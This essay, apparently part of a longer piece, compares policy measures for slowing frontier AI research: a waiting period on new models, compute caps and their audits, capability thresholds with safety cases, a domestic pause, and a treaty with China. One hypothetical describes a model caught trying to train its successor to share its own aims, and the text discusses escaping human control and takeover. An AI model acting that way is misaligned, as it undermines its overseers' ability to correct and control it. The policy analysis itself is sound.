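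One objection to export controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the controls a failure in May 2025 partly for this reason, though they also reduce his company's sales. Chinese developers can also smuggle chips or rent computing power in other countries. New controls might do little in the first year of a wait because they don't remove the chips China already has.

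Export controls may also make it harder to negotiate with China, but in September Amodei asked the United States to pursue safety coordination while "holding the line on export controls". The two aims seem partly compatible, since the White House has taken steps, which Amodei applauds, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An agreement to slow down would require much more of both countries.

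The most serious weakness of chip controls is that they do little to prevent copying. Distilling an American model takes relatively few chips, and anyone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run them. Anthropic's work on protecting its weights may therefore do as much to preserve the American lead as another limit on chip sales.

Copying also means that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil or steal, and weaker methods to steal. Suppose a 60-day wait delays American companies by 126 days in total. If Chinese companies don't slow down, an eight-month lead shrinks to about four months and a four-month lead disappears. If they lose half as much time as the Americans, the leads shrink to about six and two months.

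How much they slow down depends partly on when American companies release their models, because distillation can begin on the day of release. A developer that kept its model private until the wait ended would lose two or three months of sales.

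## Choosing between a wait and other ways to slow AI

The wait restricts only which models may do AI research. A law could instead limit the computing power that research uses, hold back models whose safeguards are too weak, or stop frontier research altogether. Leicht sorts such proposals into input limits, which reduce the resources available for AI development; safety gates, which a company must pass before going further; and speed limits, which cap how much progress is allowed at a time.

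Amodei calls the wait a speed limit, but it doesn't limit how far each new model may advance. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) counts delays to internal deployment among the input limits. That fits better, because the wait keeps researchers from using their best tool, the new model, but doesn't limit what they can do without it.

| Measure | What it limits | How an auditor checks it | Likely evasion | Who favours it |
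|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of the newest models in capability research | Filed hashes and usage logs | Passing the new model's help through older models or outside firms | Amodei, Patel, Wang |
| Compute cap | Computing power spent on capability research | Accounts of what the company's chips do | Mislabelling research, or using chips the auditor doesn't know about | AI Futures Project |
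| Capability threshold | Training or use of models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities | Tests, and judgement of the company's safety arguments | Low test scores, or persuasive but weak arguments | Amodei |
| Pause | All frontier capability research | Confirming that chips only serve customers | Stockpiling training data for later | Lifland |

### Compute caps

Larsen and Dean illustrate a compute cap with an example company that uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Under the cap, capability research falls to 19% and serving customers rises to 51%, and the company also uses more for safety research and misuse classifiers. The chips stay busy and about half of them bring in revenue, so companies should find a cap easier to accept than a rule that leaves chips idle.

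Capability research uses chips to run experiments, run AI research agents, and train the resulting models. In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, cutting all three uses tenfold during a takeoff made the rest of the takeoff last about six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

Progress does fall tenfold at first. It then partly recovers, because the company keeps the models it has already trained and goes on finding better methods, which make each remaining chip more productive. The size of the recovery depends on two quantities. One is *r*, the factor by which the cut reduces research effort. The other is β, which measures how quickly better methods become harder to find. The lasting slowdown is roughly

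slowdown = (*r* × 10^β)^(1 / (1 + β))

If β is near 0, the slowdown is *r*. If β is very large, the slowdown is the full ten times, because the company can't make up for lost chips with better methods. With invented values of 4 for *r* and 1 for β, the slowdown is about 6.3 times.

This estimate compares a company whose computing power stays constant with the same company on a tenth of it. Real companies keep buying chips, and if a company's computing power doubled every year, research capped at a tenth of the total would return to its original computing power in about 3.3 years. The simulations also treat training as one continuous run, so the company never has to start a model from scratch, and they probably understate the slowdown as a result. One important input, how much research depends on chips for experiments, comes from a poll of AI researchers. A cut made two years before AI could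 do all of a company's coding slowed progress only about fivefold.

An absolute limit on computing power for AI research would not loosen as companies built data centres. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests setting the limit at either zero or a tenth of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026.

Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap to bring a year of delay if the cap starts in January 2027. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that time to set up something more lasting.

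### Whether to limit chips or models

A formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from earlier work allows a rough comparison. It makes the rate at which a company finds better methods proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

where labour includes the work of AI agents. Suppose AI does all the labour. In the earlier invented example, a 60-day wait left 71% of AI's contribution, which would reduce the rate to about 83% of normal. Cutting research's share of the chips from 64% to 15% would reduce it to about 52%, even if just as many agents kept working. Both measures together would reduce it to about 43%.

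Tadepalli has another reason to prefer limits on chips. He argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Counting those chips, he puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. If he is right, a rule about models would affect less of the acceleration than it would if METR's guess were correct.

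*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also models progress as heavily dependent on chips. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, so a time horizon that now doubles every 3.6 months would double every 7.2 months. But the model assumes that better methods come only from more computing power for experiments, which rules out a runaway loop driven by software alone. It therefore can't show how well a cap would work against the loop that most worries Amodei.

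The AI Futures Project projects that a wait would slow AI progress less than minimum allocations for customers and safety research would while AI is weaker, but more once AI is stronger, which is when the forecasters most want extra time. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much also have less reason to object to a wait, since they should expect to lose little from it.

Lifland and his co-author compare caps with waits and judge caps about as good or slightly better, though they say they may well change their minds. They wrote the comparison partly in answer to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and prefers blocking internal deployment to moving computing power.

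### Checking a cap, and who pays for it

Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Any job that makes AI more capable would count as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as other work, and an outside auditor would check everything the company reported.

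That strict definition would subject many mixed projects to the cap. But misclassifying a project matters less under the cap than under the wait. One misclassified experiment barely changes a company's total, whereas a single forbidden request to a model still in its waiting period breaks the law, and may be the one that gives important help in building a better model.

A company could also get round a cap by paying another firm to generate training data on that firm's chips. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations. Larsen and Dean concede on their proposal's website that their basic method would not hold up against a company determined to cheat, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%,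 two-fifths more than the law allows.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) casts doubt on whether capability research has to shrink at all. In its economic model, extra computing power for safety research can come from serving customers less or from capability research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk scenario. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered that chance by at most one more percentage point.

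Those figures assume a particular limit on how much customers may lose and a particular rate at which safety research turns chips into useful knowledge. If safety research mainly needs time for people to think or for evaluators to finish their work, extra chips would help less and extra time would help more. Still, Gan's result is a reason not to slow capability research without also paying for more safety research.

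Caps have some unexpected supporters. Leicht points out that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested moving computing power from research to serving customers, and that the investor David Sacks, who is sceptical of RSI, has taken a similar position. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could game them fairly easily.

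Concern about China may also be less of an obstacle to caps than to other measures. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If American companies used only 15% of theirs for capability research, that would still be 1.35 times China's total. But several competing companies would share the American total, while China might pool its chips in one project. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed.

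### Capability thresholds

Amodei's fifth principle would hold back models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. It follows from his view that the danger depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. If he is right, a delay should also depend on those three factors.

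A wait takes no account of what a company learns about its model. In an example similar to one the AI Futures Project gave in August, a company catches its new model trying to train its successor to share the model's own aims. Under a 60-day wait alone, the company could put the same model back to work on day 61.

A threshold rule might require a safety case, which is a company's argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to stop until it had answered their objections. In August the AI Futures Project said its best guess was that a well-run system of this kind would be ideal. In a post the same group published on the day of Amodei's essay, Westover argues against relying on such a system now.

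Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them to approve models. Westover expects that they would often approve dangerous models, making them look safer than they were. Vague standards would also let an auditor favour one company over another. He adds that the system could hold American companies back so long that an adversary overtook them.

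He also thinks it would take effect too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A company can show rivals it is serious by slowing down now, because a promise to stop later is hard to believe.

Some of this criticism does not apply to Amodei's version. Westover complains that safety cases ignore the theft of models and methods, but Amodei's principle requires better security as well as better safety. The principle also covers training, so it could stop a company from building a dangerous model. Safety would still be hard to judge, especially for the most capable models, which are the ones the rule is meant for.

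Blocking training would cause a sudden jump in capability once training resumes, which is why Wang decided against it. Lifland adds that a foreign government could steal the unused methods in the meantime. A threshold would work better alongside a measure that also slows the search for methods, such as a compute cap.

If a failed test can stop a company's research, the company also has less reason to run tests in which the model might misbehave, or to release the model where the public might catch it misbehaving. Under a fixed wait, a bad result doesn't lengthen the delay, so staff can look for faults more freely.

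A safety gate and a slowdown can appeal to different people. Leicht points out that someone could oppose detailed safety rules but still want AI to advance more slowly, so that people who defend computer networks have time to react. He thinks a slower pace could even serve the interests of AI enthusiasts, since a crisis might otherwise lead the government to take control of the industry. Opponents of regulation may accept a wait more readily than a safety gate because it places fewer demands on a company's safety practices.

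### A pause

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

The aim is partly to gain time and partly to persuade China that the United States is serious. This position is firmer than the AI Futures Project's in August, when some of its members thought it was clearly good to start slowing AI aggressively right away and others thought this would have little or no benefit. They all agreed then that a strong slowdown should start by roughly when AI could do all of a company's coding.

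A domestic pause is fairly simple to write into law. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, and thinks the government could impose this rule with almost no preparation. Companies could still look for cheaper ways to run existing models, and might generate training data in advance, but they could not train a new frontier model.

Amodei replies that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". In his November essay he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. The benefits matter to him personally. In his September essay he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most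 major diseases within 5 to 10 years. On that view, many people would die because of a year's pause.

These reasons mostly concern whether a pause is desirable. Whether one is feasible depends largely on who has to stop. If Congress or the president wanted a pause, the American government could probably enforce it on a few companies whose data centres it can inspect. Getting China to stop as well would be far harder.

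The two sides also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes an extra year or two is enough. If he is right, a combination of measures that slow AI might provide that time, and a pause would give up benefits for time that companies may not need. Lifland thinks the research will take many years, in which case the American lead is too short and even a strict domestic law is only a way to reach an international agreement.

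A single company could also pause conditionally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. He argues that Scott Alexander's criticisms of unilateral pauses fail against this version. Each company could instead promise to pause if the others do, but Irving doubts that this is easier to arrange. A company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, and companies seldom do that.

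Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and later resume from a worse position. But he thinks Congress and the president may soon be willing to restrain AI whether or not China agrees to do the same. If no better method is ready, he expects them to do something blunt, such as shutting down a company or two or banning new models.

### An agreement with China

The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years, perhaps decades. It has proposed one called Plan A, under which countries would slow AI development together and make their AI research public. Lifland and Westover also mention Plan S, an international ban on developing more powerful AI until people know how to build it safely.

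Checking a foreign government is much harder than checking a company. A government could hide data centres, tamper with monitoring equipment or threaten whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and ways to alter data centres so they can only run existing models. If an agreement came before these tools were ready, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips.

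Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a danger in Plan A that would grow over time. Companies could keep researching new methods, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Chips and forbidden methods would accumulate. A country or company that secretly broke the agreement could use them all at once, and might have superintelligence within a week. Over the years, more projects would be able to try this.

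*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* presents domestic rules as more promising than international ones. But it notes that frontier AI needs many chips from a very specific supply chain, so the few countries that control that supply have some power to enforce an agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States start smaller by using its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. That work would be useful even if neither country was ready to slow down.

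### What to combine with the wait

The wait's largest gap is that research continues with older models. A compute cap would slow that research from the first day, including work on ideas that come from people. It would also make it harder for companies to use the wait to prepare one very large step. In August the AI Futures Project advised governments to choose either minimum allocations of computing power or a limit on the models used for research. By November Lifland and his co-author thought that, leaving politics aside, combining a cap and a wait would be best, because the cap works immediately and the wait matters more later.

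Both measures need a full account of the company's chips. Otherwise staff could run a waiting model on machines the auditor didn't know about. Congress could require these accounts before agreeing on a cap, and they would show how much computing power now goes to capability research.

A capability threshold would keep a model with known faults out of research even after the wait ends. Wang's testing-only rule would help supply the evidence needed to apply the threshold, and Patel's amendment would add evidence from public use.

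The wait also would not stop a model from building its successor unaided after the 60 to 90 days. Lifland and his co-author describe a freeze, which bars any model above a chosen capability level from AI research, regardless of the model's age. Setting that level just below the point where a model could build its successor unaided would prevent full RSI until lawmakers raised the level. But finding that point would require tests, which may fail to detect this ability.

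None of these measures would bind a Chinese company, since that would take an agreement with China. The wait would have nothing to restrict during a pause, but it could apply once the pause ended. If talks with China failed and American companies resumed development, a long wait and a low cap would be one way to keep them as slow as Lifland wants.
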